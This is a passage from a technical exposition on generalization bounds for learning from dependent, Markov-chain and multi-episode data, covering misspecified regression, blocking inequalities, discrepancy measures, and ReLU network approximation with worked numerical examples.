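| A constant added to $0.9x$ | 1.01 | 1.19 | 8,500 |
| A constant | 2 | 20 | 1,000 |
| A constant, when the chain switches with probability 0.95 | 2 | 1.05 | 19,000 |

Dependence does little harm when the model is only slightly wrong. With the slope fixed at 0.9 instead of 1, the persistent part of the residual is only $0.1X_t$, and its long-run variance is $0.01\cdot19 = 0.19$. The chain in the last row has the same mixing time as the others, 7 steps, but it tends to alternate, so its deviations partly cancel. Fitting the wrong model to 10,000 steps of this chain therefore works about as well as fitting it to 19,000 independent samples.

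A learner can estimate $v_\infty$ by cutting the residuals into blocks and dividing the variance of the block sums by the block length. With blocks of 64 steps, 10,000 steps of the constant model would give about 17, with a standard error of 2. This estimate is low because short blocks miss some of the covariance. The method needs far less data than estimating $\beta(64)$, but it doesn't account for regions the path never reached. It also gives too low a value if the network has fitted its training noise, because the residuals are then too small.

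### The worst case over all chains

How much can a wrong model cost at a given mixing time? Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, answer this for linear predictions $\langle w,x\rangle$ from $d$-dimensional inputs on a stationary finite chain. Let $\sigma^2$ be the mean squared residual of the best $w$. In the agnostic setting, where the residual may depend on the input, every method has an expected excess risk of at least

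$$c\,\frac{t_{\text{mix}}\,\sigma^2 d}{n}$$

on some problem with mixing time at most $t_{\text{mix}}$, once $n$ exceeds a constant times $d^2t_{\text{mix}}\sigma^2$. Keeping only one sample in every $t_{\text{mix}}\log n$ or so matches this up to logarithms. If the residuals are independent noise, the best possible rate is $\sigma^2d/n$ up to logarithms, the same as for independent data.

The proof constructs chains that look alike but have different best predictors. In one dimension, suppose the states are $\pm1$, the target is always 1, and the predictions are $wx$. No single $w$ predicts 1 in both states, so the model is wrong. The best $w$ is $\mathbb E[XY]/\mathbb E[X^2]=\mathbb E[X]$, the share of time in $+1$ minus the share in $-1$.

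Suppose one chain leaves either state with probability 0.05, so its best slope is 0. Another leaves $+1$ with probability 0.053 and is otherwise the same, so its best slope is $-0.003/0.103=-0.029$. A path of 10,000 steps spends about 5,000 of them at $+1$, so the observed frequency of leaving $+1$ has a standard error of 0.003, as large as the difference between the chains. The total variation distance between the two path distributions is about 0.37, so one can simulate the chains jointly and get identical data more than 60% of the time. Given identical data, any method returns the same slope for both chains, so it misses one of the best slopes by at least 0.0146. With 10,000 independent draws of the state, the average would have a standard error of 0.01, and the two slopes would be almost three standard errors apart.

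In $d$ dimensions, Bresler and colleagues use the $2d$ points $\pm e_i$, where $e_i$ is the $i$-th unit vector. The chain leaves some of the points $e_i$ with probability $\varepsilon+\delta$ and all other points with probability $\varepsilon$. Each $e_i$ gets about $n/(2d)$ visits, too few to detect a difference $\delta$ of order $\sqrt{d\varepsilon/n}$. This difference shifts the best weight in coordinate $i$ by about $\delta/(2\varepsilon)$, so the squared shift is of order $d/(\varepsilon n)$. Since the mixing time is of order $1/\varepsilon$, this gives the lower bound.

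If the one-dimensional model had a constant term, least squares would fit the target perfectly on the same data as soon as the path had visited both states. The factor $t_{\text{mix}}$ therefore comes from the chain and the model class together.

Another of their lower bounds holds even for a correct model without noise. It uses a chain structured like the two-room example. The target in the far room is either $+1$ or $-1$, and a path that stays in the near room gives no information about which. With the two-room probabilities, the proof shows that every method has an excess risk of at least $0.0475\cdot0.999^{n-1}$ for one of the two targets. This bound is 0.043 after 100 steps, 0.017 after 1,000 and about two in a million after 10,000. Slow mixing therefore requires a burn-in even when the model is correct, but this part of the excess risk shrinks exponentially with $n$.

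### Hoeffding and Bernstein on blocks

Some problems with a wrong model have to pay the factor $t_{\text{mix}}$, but blocking with Hoeffding's inequality puts it into the bound for every problem. Suppose that blocks of $k$ steps are independent of one another, and that the $V_t$ have mean zero and never exceed $b$ in size. Hoeffding's inequality for the $n/k$ block averages gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

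$$\frac1n\sum_tV_t\le b\sqrt{\frac{2k\log(1/\delta)}n}.$$

Bernstein's inequality for the same blocks gives

$$\frac1n\sum_tV_t\le\sqrt{\frac{2v_k\log(1/\delta)}n}+\frac{2bk\log(1/\delta)}{3n},\qquad v_k=\frac1k\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^kV_t\Big)^2\Big].$$

Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the averaging within a block, so it loses the factor $k$ even when the steps are independent. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of the block sum. If the $V_t$ are uncorrelated, $v_k$ equals the variance of a single step for any block length, and $k$ remains only in the last term of the bound, which falls like $1/n$.

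The difference is largest for the average at the end of the blocking section. Its terms have independent random signs, with size 1 in one state and 0.1 in the other. The table compares this average with the loss that is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The table uses the alternate blocks from that section and an error probability of 0.05, not counting the allowance for dependence between blocks. The last column applies Bernstein's inequality to independent samples, one for each step in the blocks.

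| Quantity averaged | Steps in the path | Hoeffding, blocks | Bernstein, blocks | Bernstein, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss set by the state | 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.083 | 0.018 |
| Loss set by the state | 1,000,000 | 0.018 | 0.0074 | 0.0017 |
| Random signs | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Random signs | 1,000,000 | 0.035 | 0.0029 | 0.0025 |

For the random signs, blocking at a million steps does little harm beyond discarding half of the path. For the state-dependent loss, a factor of about four remains, which is the real effect of its long-run variance.

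### From one average to a class

Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data*, use this observation to bound least squares when the linear model is wrong. As in the proof for correct models, the comparison between recorded and fresh inputs affects only the burn-in. The sum of the residuals times the inputs determines the final rate, and for it they use a Bernstein-type inequality on blocks. For stationary data and $d$ inputs, the excess risk after the burn-in is at most

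$$\frac{c\,v_k\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}n,$$

where $v_k$ is now the largest value over all directions. The constant $c$ can be close to 2 if the burn-in is long enough. The number of blocks $n/k$ has to exceed a multiple of $d+\mathsf h^2\log(1/\delta)$, where $\mathsf h^2$ bounds the fourth moment of the standardized inputs, and $\frac nk\beta(k)$ has to be smaller than a multiple of $\delta$. A further condition limits how heavy the tails of the block sums may be.

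In nonlinear classes the last term of Bernstein's inequality causes trouble. Consider the differences $h=f-f_*$ of size $\|h\|=r$, and suppose that a cover needs $N$ of them. Applying the inequality to all $N$ at once bounds the average of $W_th(X_t)$, apart from its mean and up to constants, by

$$r\sqrt{\frac{v\log N}n}+\frac{k\,b_W\,\|h\|_\infty\log N}n,$$

where $v$ is the largest value of $v_k$, $b_W$ bounds the residuals and $\|h\|_\infty$ is the largest value of $|h|$. The error $r$ of the fitted function satisfies $r^2\lesssim$ this expression. The square root alone would give $r^2$ of order $v\log N/n$. But if we know only that $\|h\|_\infty\le B$, the last term adds $k\,b_WB\log N/n$, which has the same order in $n$ and contains the block length, so boundedness alone is again not enough.

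In their 2024 paper, Ziemann and colleagues avoid this by requiring that functions with a small mean square also have small peaks. For bounded functions, a class is weakly sub-Gaussian if

$$\|h\|_\infty\le L\,\|h\|^{\eta}$$

for constants $L\ge1$ and $0<\eta\le1$. The last term then shrinks with $r$ and falls below the leading one when $n$ exceeds about

$$v\log N\Big(\frac{k\,b_W L}{v}\Big)^{2/\eta}.$$

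On a finite state space, the condition holds with $\eta=1$ and $L=1/\sqrt{\pi_\star}$, where $\pi_\star$ is the smallest stationary probability. It holds with $\eta=2s/(2s+d)$ for functions with bounded derivatives up to order $s$ on a bounded $d$-dimensional region that the inputs fill fairly evenly. The condition is the same restriction on concentrated errors as in the previous section, since it implies $m_4(h)\le L^2m_2(h)^{1+\eta}$.

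The exponent $2/\eta$ makes the burn-in very sensitive to smoothness. With $k=64$, the factor $k^{2/\eta}$ is about 4,100 for $\eta=1$. In ten dimensions, it is 17 million for functions with five bounded derivatives and $5\times10^{21}$ for functions with only one. Ziemann and colleagues warn that the burn-in can be exponential in the dimension unless the smoothness grows with it.

A different sufficient condition applies to parametric classes, including networks. The output must change at a bounded rate with the parameters, and a predictor's mean squared difference from the best predictor must grow at least as fast as some power of the distance between their parameters. This holds fairly generally, but the power, which determines $\eta$, is usually hard to find. For unbounded inputs, a norm that allows normal-like tails replaces the largest value, and the noise level then involves a moment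 slightly above the second.

### The noise level and the lower bound

For a weakly sub-Gaussian class with $p$ parameters and stationary $\beta$-mixing data, the 2024 theorem bounds the squared distance between the fitted function and $f_*$, after the burn-in, by

$$\frac{c\,v\,(p+\log(1/\delta))}n .$$

Here $v$ is the largest variance of $\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{t\le k}W_th(X_t)/\|h\|$ over the relevant directions $h$. The mixing time does not appear explicitly. In the opening example, the class with one value per state has $p=2$ and $v=1$, and the class of constants has $p=1$ and $v$ close to 20. The theorem reproduces their excess risks, $2/n$ and $20/n$, up to a constant factor.

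This does not contradict the lower bound, because $v$ itself can contain the mixing time. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\Big(\sum_{t\le k}V_t\Big)^2\le k\sum_{t\le k}V_t^2,$$

so $v_k$ is at most $k$ times the variance of one step, with equality if $V_t$ is constant within each block. The 2023 paper by Ziemann and colleagues uses this to explain the relation to the work of Bresler and colleagues. The lower bound concerns the worst chain with a given mixing time, whereas their theorem describes one fixed process. On the worst-case chain the product of residual and input is nearly the state itself, which persists for about $1/\varepsilon$ steps. Its long-run variance is about $2/\varepsilon$, so the upper bound contains the factor $t_{\text{mix}}$ exactly where the lower bound requires it.

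The long-run variance of the products $W_th(X_t)$ can be far smaller than the upper bound implied by the mixing time. However, a slowly mixing chain still needs long blocks, which lengthen the burn-in.

The theorem requires either a convex class or a residual with $\mathbb E[W_t\mid X_t]=0$. This condition on the residual is weaker than martingale difference noise because it conditions only on the current input rather than the whole past. If the learner in the opening example cannot see the state, the constant 0 is the best possible prediction from its inputs, and the learner's class is correct in this weaker sense. Its excess risk is still $20/n$.

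Convexity is a restrictive requirement for networks, since the average of two networks is usually not a network of the same size. Without it, least squares can converge slowly even on independent data. Let the class contain only the constants $+1$ and $-1$, and shift the targets in the example to have mean $\mu$. Choosing the wrong constant gives an excess risk of $4\mu$. With 10,000 independent samples and the least favourable $\mu$, the expected excess risk is 0.0096, compared with 0.0002 for the class of all constants. For the two-constant class on the trajectory, it is 0.030. Dependence multiplies the error by only $\sqrt{10}$ here, because the error falls like $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. Ziemann and colleagues point out that Audibert's star estimator removes the convexity requirement. It fits a second time along the segments that join the first fit to the other functions in the class.

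### Slow mixing, other losses and networks

When dependence decays only algebraically, the block length grows like a power of $n$. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, still obtain the rate for independent data in some of these cases. They use $\beta(k)$ only to choose the block length $m$, and measure the variance with $\rho(k)$, the largest correlation between any function of one observation and any function of the observation $k$ steps later. For equally weighted data, their bound on the squared error $r^2$ is, up to constants and logarithms of the failure probability, the solution of

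$$r^2=\frac{K}{n}\Big(K_\rho+m\min\{2,\,r/C\}\Big),\qquad K_\rho=1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho(k),$$

where $K$ is essentially the logarithm of the covering number and $C$ is a constant with $\|h\|\ge C\|h\|_\infty$. This last condition is the weakly sub-Gaussian one with $\eta=1$. Suppose $\beta(k)$ falls like $k^{-2}$, so that $m$ grows like $n^{1/3}$, and $K$ is fixed. Without a positive $C$ the squared error falls like $n^{-2/3}$. With one, the product $mr$ tends to zero and the rate is $1/n$, provided that $K_\rho$ is finite. At a million steps, these rates differ by a factor of 100 before constants.

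The factor $K_\rho$ is 19 for the two-state chain. That is the right size for a learner who predicts a constant without seeing the state, but too large for the class with one value per state, whose actual factor is 1. The bound also compares the fit with the best of all functions rather than the best in the class, so it includes the squared approximation error of a wrong model, multiplied by at least four.

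Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, find the conditions of the 2024 theorem restrictive or hard to verify. They note that sharp values of $L$ and $\eta$ exist only for simple classes such as linear functions. Their method avoids deflation for maximum likelihood, which covers losses other than squared loss, but it needs many independent trajectories and a correct model.

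For a wrong network trained on one trajectory, Amorino and colleagues prove a bound without convexity. The network has one hidden layer, its parameters lie in a bounded set, and inputs and targets may be unbounded with normal-like tails. If $\beta(k)\le k^{-\zeta}$ with $\zeta>4$, the excess risk of the exact minimizer on $T$ steps is, for fixed dimensions, at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}n},\qquad n=T^{(\zeta-4)/(\zeta+2)} .$$

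The quantity $n$, called the effective sample size, describes the bound and not the accuracy of the fit. With $\zeta=10$, a million steps give $n=1{,}000$, and halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data. With $\zeta=5$, a million steps give $n=8$. The proof bounds the largest gap between the training average and the risk over the whole function class, and it replaces steps $T/n$ apart with independent ones. It therefore doesn't use the small variance of nearly optimal functions or the long-run variance of the residuals.

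## Samples whose distribution changes, and data from many episodes

Samples from a trajectory can violate the "identically distributed" part of the i.i.d. assumption in three ways. The chain may start away from its stationary distribution, each time step of an episode may have its own distribution, or the agent may change its policy while collecting data.

### Three sources of change

If the two-state chain with switching probability 0.05 starts in state $+1$, its mean after $k$ steps is $0.9^k$, so the average over $T$ steps has mean about $10/T$ instead of the stationary mean 0. On one path of 10,000 steps this bias is 0.001, far below the standard error of 0.044. If the same 10,000 steps come from 100 episodes of 100 steps, the bias is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.04. Adding more episodes of the same length reduces the standard error but not the bias. The bias is an error if the risk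 is defined under the stationary distribution, but 0.1 is the correct mean if the risk is defined over new 100-step episodes with the same start.

For one long path, Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016), in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*, use the mixing coefficient to account for the starting state. They keep every $a$-th step and replace the kept steps with independent draws from the stationary distribution. With $m$ kept steps, this changes the probability of any event by at most $m\beta(a)$, where $\beta(a)$ now measures how far the distribution $a$ steps ahead is from the stationary distribution. On the two-state chain, $\beta(a) = 0.5\cdot0.9^a$ from either start, so keeping every hundredth of 10,000 steps changes the probability by at most 0.0013. Applying the bound still requires knowing $\beta(a)$.

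A robot that starts every episode standing still and is in mid-stride by step 50 is an example of the second source. The distribution of its state changes from step to step, although whole episodes are i.i.d. If the risk averages over the steps of a fresh episode, as in the work of Ziemann and Tu, training and test data have the same mixture of steps, so there is no bias. The changing distribution can still make parts of the input space hard to learn.

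A changing policy is the hardest case, because the distribution at the next step may differ from everything in the record.

### Counting episodes or counting steps

Shekhtman and colleagues compare three effective sample sizes in the bound for $m$ independent episodes of $T$ steps. Treating each episode as one example gives $m$, and blocking within episodes gives about $mT/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the block length. The best case is $mT$. For 100 episodes of 1,000 steps of the two-state chain and a failure probability of 0.05, their formula gives $\kappa=132$, so the three sample sizes are 100, about 760 and 100,000. With episodes of 100 steps, $\kappa$ is longer than the episode, so blocking does not increase the effective sample size.

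*Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) determined the right sample count for linear regression. The inputs have $n$ coordinates, and the target is a scalar linear function of the input plus martingale difference noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Least squares uses all $mT$ pairs, and the risk is the average squared error over a new episode.

Their most extreme example shows why steps can count even when they bring no new inputs. Draw $x_1$ from a standard normal distribution and repeat it for the whole episode. The $T$ targets of an episode have fresh noise, so their average is one observation with noise variance $\sigma^2/T$. Regression on $m$ such observations has expected excess risk

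$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\cdot\frac{n}{m-n-1},\qquad m>n+1 .$$

For $n=10$, $T=100$ and $m=20$, this is $0.011\,\sigma^2$, about twice the $0.005\,\sigma^2$ from 2,000 independent inputs. But with two episodes, the data cover only two of the ten directions, and making the episodes longer does not help.

The general theorem replaces mixing with a small-ball condition on the whole episode. Let $S_v$ be the average of $\langle v,x_t\rangle^2$ over the episode. For every direction $v$ and every $\varepsilon>0$,

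$$P\big(S_v\le\varepsilon\,\mathbb E S_v\big)\le(c\,\varepsilon)^{\alpha}.$$

An episode may not, in other words, have a high chance of nearly missing a direction. Normal processes satisfy this with $\alpha=1/2$ and $c=2e$ once their inputs spread in every direction. If $m$ is at least a constant times $n$, the excess risk is then at most of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2n}{mT}.$$

This is the rate for $mT$ independent examples. It holds for linear systems whose states grow exponentially, where least squares on a single trajectory can fail to converge to the truth. The user needs to know that the episodes are independent, the model is correct and no direction is nearly absent from the data, but doesn't need a mixing time.

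A correct model matters as much as resets, because resets don't bring the effective sample size up to $mT$ when the residuals persist over time. In the earlier example with targets $Y_t=X_t+W_t$ on the two-state chain, suppose the learner can predict only a constant. With 100 episodes of 100 steps, each started in equilibrium, its excess risk is 0.00182, about the same as with 1,100 independent samples. One path of 10,000 steps is equivalent to 1,000 independent samples. If the state never changed within an episode, the 100 episodes would be equivalent to only about 200.

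### Too few episodes

When $m$ is smaller than $n$, Tu and colleagues prove that the rate can be worse. Their hard case is a random walk, $x_t=x_{t-1}+w_t$ with normal steps. For $mT\ge n$, test episodes as long as the training episodes and $m$ below a constant times $n$, no method can guarantee an excess risk below the order of

$$\frac{\sigma^2n^2}{m^2T}.$$

Take $n=10$, $T=100$, $m=2$ and $\sigma=1$. Leaving out constants, the lower bound is $100/400=0.25$, and the rate for independent data is $10/200=0.05$.

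The loss comes from the smoothness of the walk. A path splits into independent patterns over time, from a slow drift to ever faster wiggles, and the $k$-th pattern carries about $2/(\pi^2(k-\frac12)^2)$ of the total variance. The first carries 81% and the fifth 1%. To determine ten coefficients from two paths, least squares needs five patterns from each, and the fifth, which has the least variance, limits the accuracy. The proof sketch by Tu and colleagues includes an equation for the size of this effect. Solving it with the constants kept gives a risk near $2n^2/(m^2T)$, or 0.5 in the example, against 0.053 for 200 i.i.d. normal inputs. The gap is therefore nearer tenfold than fivefold. It grows with $n/m$, so it could not appear in the one-dimensional systems of the least-squares section.

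Least squares matches the lower bound up to logarithms for linear systems in which noise reaches every direction, no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value and the matrix is diagonalizable. The constant depends on how well conditioned the system is. In a simulation with $n=5$ and $T=50$, Tu and colleagues compared the risk when training on trajectories with the risk when training on independent draws from the distribution at each time step. They varied the largest eigenvalue from 0.98 to 1.02 and averaged over 1,000 trials. The ratio of the two risks depended strongly on the eigenvalue with up to five episodes, but quickly levelled off with more.

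Testing on longer episodes than those used in training raises the error even when $m$ is large. For the random walk, the excess risk grows by a factor of $T'/T$, where $T'$ is the test length, because the states keep spreading. A model trained on 100-step episodes has about ten times the excess risk on 1,000-step episodes as on 100-step ones.

A changing distribution can also increase the error when the inputs are independent. Suppose the inputs at different steps are independent, but their variance doubles at every step. The inputs at the last step are the largest and determine the first $m$ directions well. The inputs one step earlier have half the variance and determine the next $m$ directions, and so on. The last direction depends on inputs about $n/m$ steps before the end, whose variance is smaller by a factor $2^{n/m}$. Tu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\sigma^2 2^{c\,n/m}/T$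 for some constant $c>0$ when $m$ is small compared with $n$. If $c$ were 1, this expression for two episodes of 100 steps would be $0.32\,\sigma^2$ for $n=10$ and about $10^{13}\sigma^2$ for $n=100$. If the variance grows only like a power of $t$, the rate is again $n/(mT)$, with a constant that depends on the power.

### Maximum likelihood on whole episodes

The argument for linear regression relies on an explicit formula for the least-squares solution. Shekhtman and colleagues extend the count $mT$ to other models by learning the distribution of a whole episode. They fit $p$ parameters $\theta$ by maximum likelihood over a fine grid of $N$ parameter values. They compare two episode distributions $P$ and $Q$ using the squared Hellinger distance $d_H^2(P,Q)=\int(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)^2$.

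The first step uses only the independence of episodes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared distance between the fitted and the true distribution is at most $4\log(2N/\delta)/m$ plus a small term for the grid. This bound does not yet improve with longer episodes.

It enters in the second step. Near the true parameter $\theta_*$,

$$d_H^2(\theta,\theta_*)\approx\tfrac14(\theta-\theta_*)^\top I(\theta_*)(\theta-\theta_*),$$

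where $I$ is the Fisher information of an episode, the expected curvature of its log-likelihood. The information is a sum over time steps, so it grows in proportion to $T$ if every step is informative. A distance of order $1/m$ between episode distributions therefore means a squared parameter error of order $1/(mT)$. Weighted by the average information per step, the error is at most of order $\log(N/\delta)/(mT)$, which is $p/(mT)$ up to logarithms. The remaining work is to show that the estimate gets close enough to $\theta_*$ for the approximation to hold.

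For the two-state chain, let $\theta$ be the probability of staying. One episode has information $(T-1)/(\theta(1-\theta))$, so the squared error is of order $\theta(1-\theta)/(mT)$, the right rate up to logarithms. The number of episodes required is much less sharp. It is of order

$$\frac{\log(T/(\mu\delta))}{\theta^2(1-\theta)^2}$$

if the user knows that $\theta$ lies between $\mu$ and $1-\mu$. With $\theta=0.95$, $T=100$, $\mu=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 5,400 episodes before constants. Counting how often the chain stays gives the same rate after about 63 steps in total, so here the method demands thousands of times more data than the problem does.

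The method assumes that the true distribution belongs to the model, that the likelihood is smooth in the parameters, that different parameters give distinguishable episodes, and that the first two derivatives of the log-likelihood have controlled moments. It does not require mixing or stationarity. If the log-likelihood is concave in the parameters, the number of episodes need only grow like a power of $\log T$. Otherwise the method can require about $T$ episodes, times logarithmic factors. Shekhtman and colleagues apply the method to four examples, none of which is a general deep network: a mixture of two-state chains, linear regression with non-normal noise, a system with a sine activation function, and a sequence model with linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism in language models.

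### Measuring drift by what it does to the losses

For a changing policy, total variation distance between the old and new distributions is often too pessimistic, because a large change in the data may hardly affect the predictors under consideration. The discrepancy counts only changes that alter their losses. In their 2018 paper, Kuznetsov and Mohri define it for the risk at the next step given the past. Let $f(Z_t)$ be the loss of a predictor at step $t$, and give the training steps weights $q_t$ that add up to 1. Then

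$$\operatorname{disc}(q)=\sup_f\Big(\mathbb E[f(Z_{T+1})\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_T]-\sum_{t=1}^Tq_t\,\mathbb E[f(Z_t)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}]\Big).$$

The discrepancy is zero for i.i.d. data, and it can also be zero for a process that drifts. Suppose a walker steps left with probability $p$ and right otherwise, and every predictor forecasts the next position as the current one plus a constant. The forecast error has the same distribution wherever the walker is, so the discrepancy is zero even though the position is not stationary. If the predictors may also rescale the position, their errors depend on where the walker is, and the discrepancy is generally positive.

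For losses of at most $M$ in size and a finite class of $N$ predictors, their bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor satisfies

$$\mathbb E[f(Z_{T+1})\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_T]\le\sum_tq_tf(Z_t)+\operatorname{disc}(q)+M\|q\|_2\sqrt{2\log(N/\delta)} .$$

Equal weights on $w$ steps give $\|q\|_2=1/\sqrt w$.

Suppose an agent has two actions and raises the probability of the second from 0 to 1 at a constant speed over 10,000 steps. The loss depends only on the action and lies between 0 and 1, and there are 1,100 predictors, one of which has loss 0 on the first action and loss 1 on the second. With equal weights on all steps, the discrepancy is 0.5 and the last term is 0.045. With equal weights on only the most recent 1,260 steps, they are 0.063 and 0.126, a total of 0.19, the smallest for any window. If the policy keeps changing at that speed, recording more steps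 will not lower this total. Halving the speed lowers it only to 0.15. If no predictor's losses on the two actions differed by more than 0.1, then at the original speed the best window would be about 5,850 steps, with a total of 0.088, and using all 10,000 steps would give 0.095.

Weights can also remove the discrepancy on a stationary chain. If the two-state chain is now in $+1$, its next state is $+1$ with probability 0.95, while in the long run the training steps are split evenly between the two states. Giving weight only to the steps that followed a visit to $+1$ makes the discrepancy zero and keeps about half the data. In a continuous state space no state recurs exactly, so one would have to pool similar states.

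The bound needs no mixing assumption because $f(Z_t)$ minus its conditional mean is a martingale difference. The discrepancy term contains all the effects of dependence and drift, and the user has to know or estimate it. Kuznetsov and Mohri show how to estimate it under further assumptions. Some such assumption is unavoidable because the distribution could jump at step $T+1$, where there is no data.

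### Sequential complexity

For infinite classes, the same bound requires a measure of capacity suited to data that depend on their own past. Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari developed one for online learning, in which an opponent may choose each input after seeing what came before. The opponent's strategy is a binary tree of inputs, and a coin flip at each step decides which branch to follow, so each input depends on all earlier flips. A sequential cover is a set of trees of predicted values such that, for any function in the class and any path, at least one tree in the set stays close to the function's values along that path.

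Thresholds on $[0,1]$, which output 1 above some point and 0 below it, show the difference from the ordinary covering number. On $T$ fixed inputs, they produce at most $T+1$ patterns. If an opponent instead picks each input as the midpoint of the remaining interval, some threshold matches each of the $2^T$ possible sequences of flips. For $T=10{,}000$, the natural logarithms of these counts are about 9.2 and 6,931, and the second makes the bound useless.

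Kuznetsov and Mohri avoid this worst case by averaging the covering number over trees that the process generates. In their example, a two-state chain that repeats its state with probability $2/3$, the average is 2. With 10,000 steps, losses up to 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the last term of their bound is 0.027 using this average and 1.18 using the worst-case covering number. However, computing the average requires some knowledge of the process, while the worst-case number depends only on the class.

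By Kuznetsov and Mohri's account, Rakhlin and his co-authors bound a different quantity from the one a forecaster wants. It is the largest value over the class of

$$\sum_tq_t\big(\mathbb E[f(Z_t)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}]-f(Z_t)\big),$$

the gap between the average conditional risk along the observed path and the training loss. If $X_{t+1}=X_t$, every term after the first is zero, but the path still gives no information about other states.

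In the two-state chain with switching probability 0.05, suppose the loss is 1 in state $+1$ and 0 in state $-1$. Over 10,000 steps, the training average typically differs from the stationary risk of 0.5 by about 0.022. Each step's conditional mean loss is 0.5 plus 0.9 times the previous loss's deviation from 0.5, so the martingale part of this error, which the sequential bound controls, is only about a tenth of it, or 0.0022. The rest is the difference between the average conditional risk and the stationary risk, and bounding it requires a mixing condition or a discrepancy term.

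### A bound for feedforward networks

Do, Nguyen and Ho (2023), in *A Generalization Bound of Deep Neural Networks for Dependent Data*, combine drift, dependence and a deep network in one theorem about a single sequence. The data are $\phi$-mixing, and the distribution of the $t$-th example approaches a target distribution, with total variation distance $\mu_t$ at step $t$. For losses between 0 and 1, they state that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every predictor satisfies

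$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\hat{\mathfrak R}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mu_t+3\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2T}},\qquad\Delta=1+2\sum_{k=1}^T\phi(k).$$

Here $R$ is the risk under the target distribution, $\hat R$ is the training average, and $2\hat{\mathfrak R}$ is the Rademacher complexity from the blocking section, computed on the recorded path and without the absolute value. For networks, $\hat{\mathfrak R}$ is at most a known expression for i.i.d. data that involves the norms of the weight matrices. If $\mu_t$ falls like $1/\sqrt t$ and $\phi(k)$ like $1/k$, the bound falls like $1/\sqrt T$ up to logarithms.

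Using the bound requires knowing both rates. For the two-state chain started in $+1$, the drift term after 10,000 steps is only 0.0005. But a first step to $-1$ moves the chain far from where it would otherwise be, so $\phi(k)=0.95\cdot0.9^k$, nearly twice the value in equilibrium. This gives $\Delta\approx18$ and a last term of 0.74 for $\delta=0.05$. For the autoregressive process, $\phi(k)=1$ at every lag, so the bound is useless.

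A more serious problem is that $\hat{\mathfrak R}$ contains no factor for dependence. To derive this term, Do and colleagues attach independent random signs to the differences between the data and a fresh copy of the sequence. For independent data this leaves the distribution unchanged, because one can swap any single example with its copy. On a trajectory, such a swap breaks the link to the neighbouring steps. The resulting lemma fails on the two-state chain in equilibrium. For the two functions that indicate state $+1$ and state $-1$, the expected largest gap after 10,000 steps is 0.017, which exceeds the lemma's upper bound of 0.008.

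In this small example the last term of the theorem is large enough to cover the error, but in a rich class it is not. A counterexample uses the chain that repeats its input with probability 0.95 and otherwise draws a fresh one from a continuous distribution. The input space is divided into a great many tiny cells, and each of $e^{10{,}000}$ functions assigns 0 or 1 to every cell by a fair coin flip. After ten million steps, the theorem bounds the gap between risk and training average by 0.095, but the largest gap in the class is about 0.14, so the theorem as stated is false.

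Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016) introduce the random signs in a valid order. They first replace the blocks of the trajectory with independent ones, as Yu does, and then attach one sign to each block. The capacity term therefore depends on the number of blocks rather than the number of steps, which restores the deflation missing from the network bound. For non-stationary data, their bound also adds the average discrepancy between the training steps and the target step.

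## How the network's size and the target's smoothness enter the bound

The bounds so far assume a fixed function class, but in practice practitioners choose the network's width and depth. A larger network can approximate the true function $f^*$ more closely but can also fit noise more easily, so the best size depends on the amount of data and the smoothness of $f^*$.

The target $f^*$ has smoothness $s=q+r$, where $q$ is a whole number and $0<r\le1$, if all its derivatives of order $q$ exist and each differs between any two points by at most a constant times the $r$-th power of the distance between them. Smoothness 2 means that the slopes change at a bounded rate.

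### Approximation error against capacity

Rectified linear units (ReLU) pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of such units computes a piecewise linear function, which can have more pieces if the network is larger. For a target of smoothness $s$ with $d$ bounded inputs, the squared error of the best network of width $N$ and depth $L$ falls as $(NL)^{-4s/d}$, up to logarithms, if the depth grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the width.

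If the weights can be arbitrarily large, the network can produce arbitrarily narrow spikes. No finite set of functions then comes close to every such network at all inputs, so the covering number is infinite. Theorems for these networks instead measure capacity by the pseudo-dimension $D$. This is the largest number of input points at which one can set thresholds so that functions in the class produce all $2^D$ patterns of lying above or below them. Linear functions of $d$ variables have $D=d$. For a ReLU network with $W$ weights, Bartlett and co-authors show that $D$ is at most of order $WL\log W$. Since $W$ is about $N^2L$, this is $(NL)^2$ up to logarithms.

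Both terms therefore depend on the product $M=NL$. For $n$ independent samples, the squared error of the fitted network is of order

$$M^{-4s/d}+\frac{M^2}{n}.$$

The two terms are equal when $M^2=n^{d/(2s+d)}$, and each is then $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. Stone proved in 1982 that no method has a faster rate over all functions of smoothness $s$.

With $s=2$, $d=4$ and a million samples, the best $M^2$ is 1,000 and each term is 0.001. The network could be 32 units wide and a few layers deep, or a few units wide and 32 layers deep. The table also shows the capacity term for 5,200 samples, a number that the next subsection explains. These figures omit constants and logarithms.

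| $M^2$ | Approximation term | Capacity term, 1,000,000 samples | Capacity term, 5,200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.0019 |
| 72 | 0.014 | 0.00007 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.9 |

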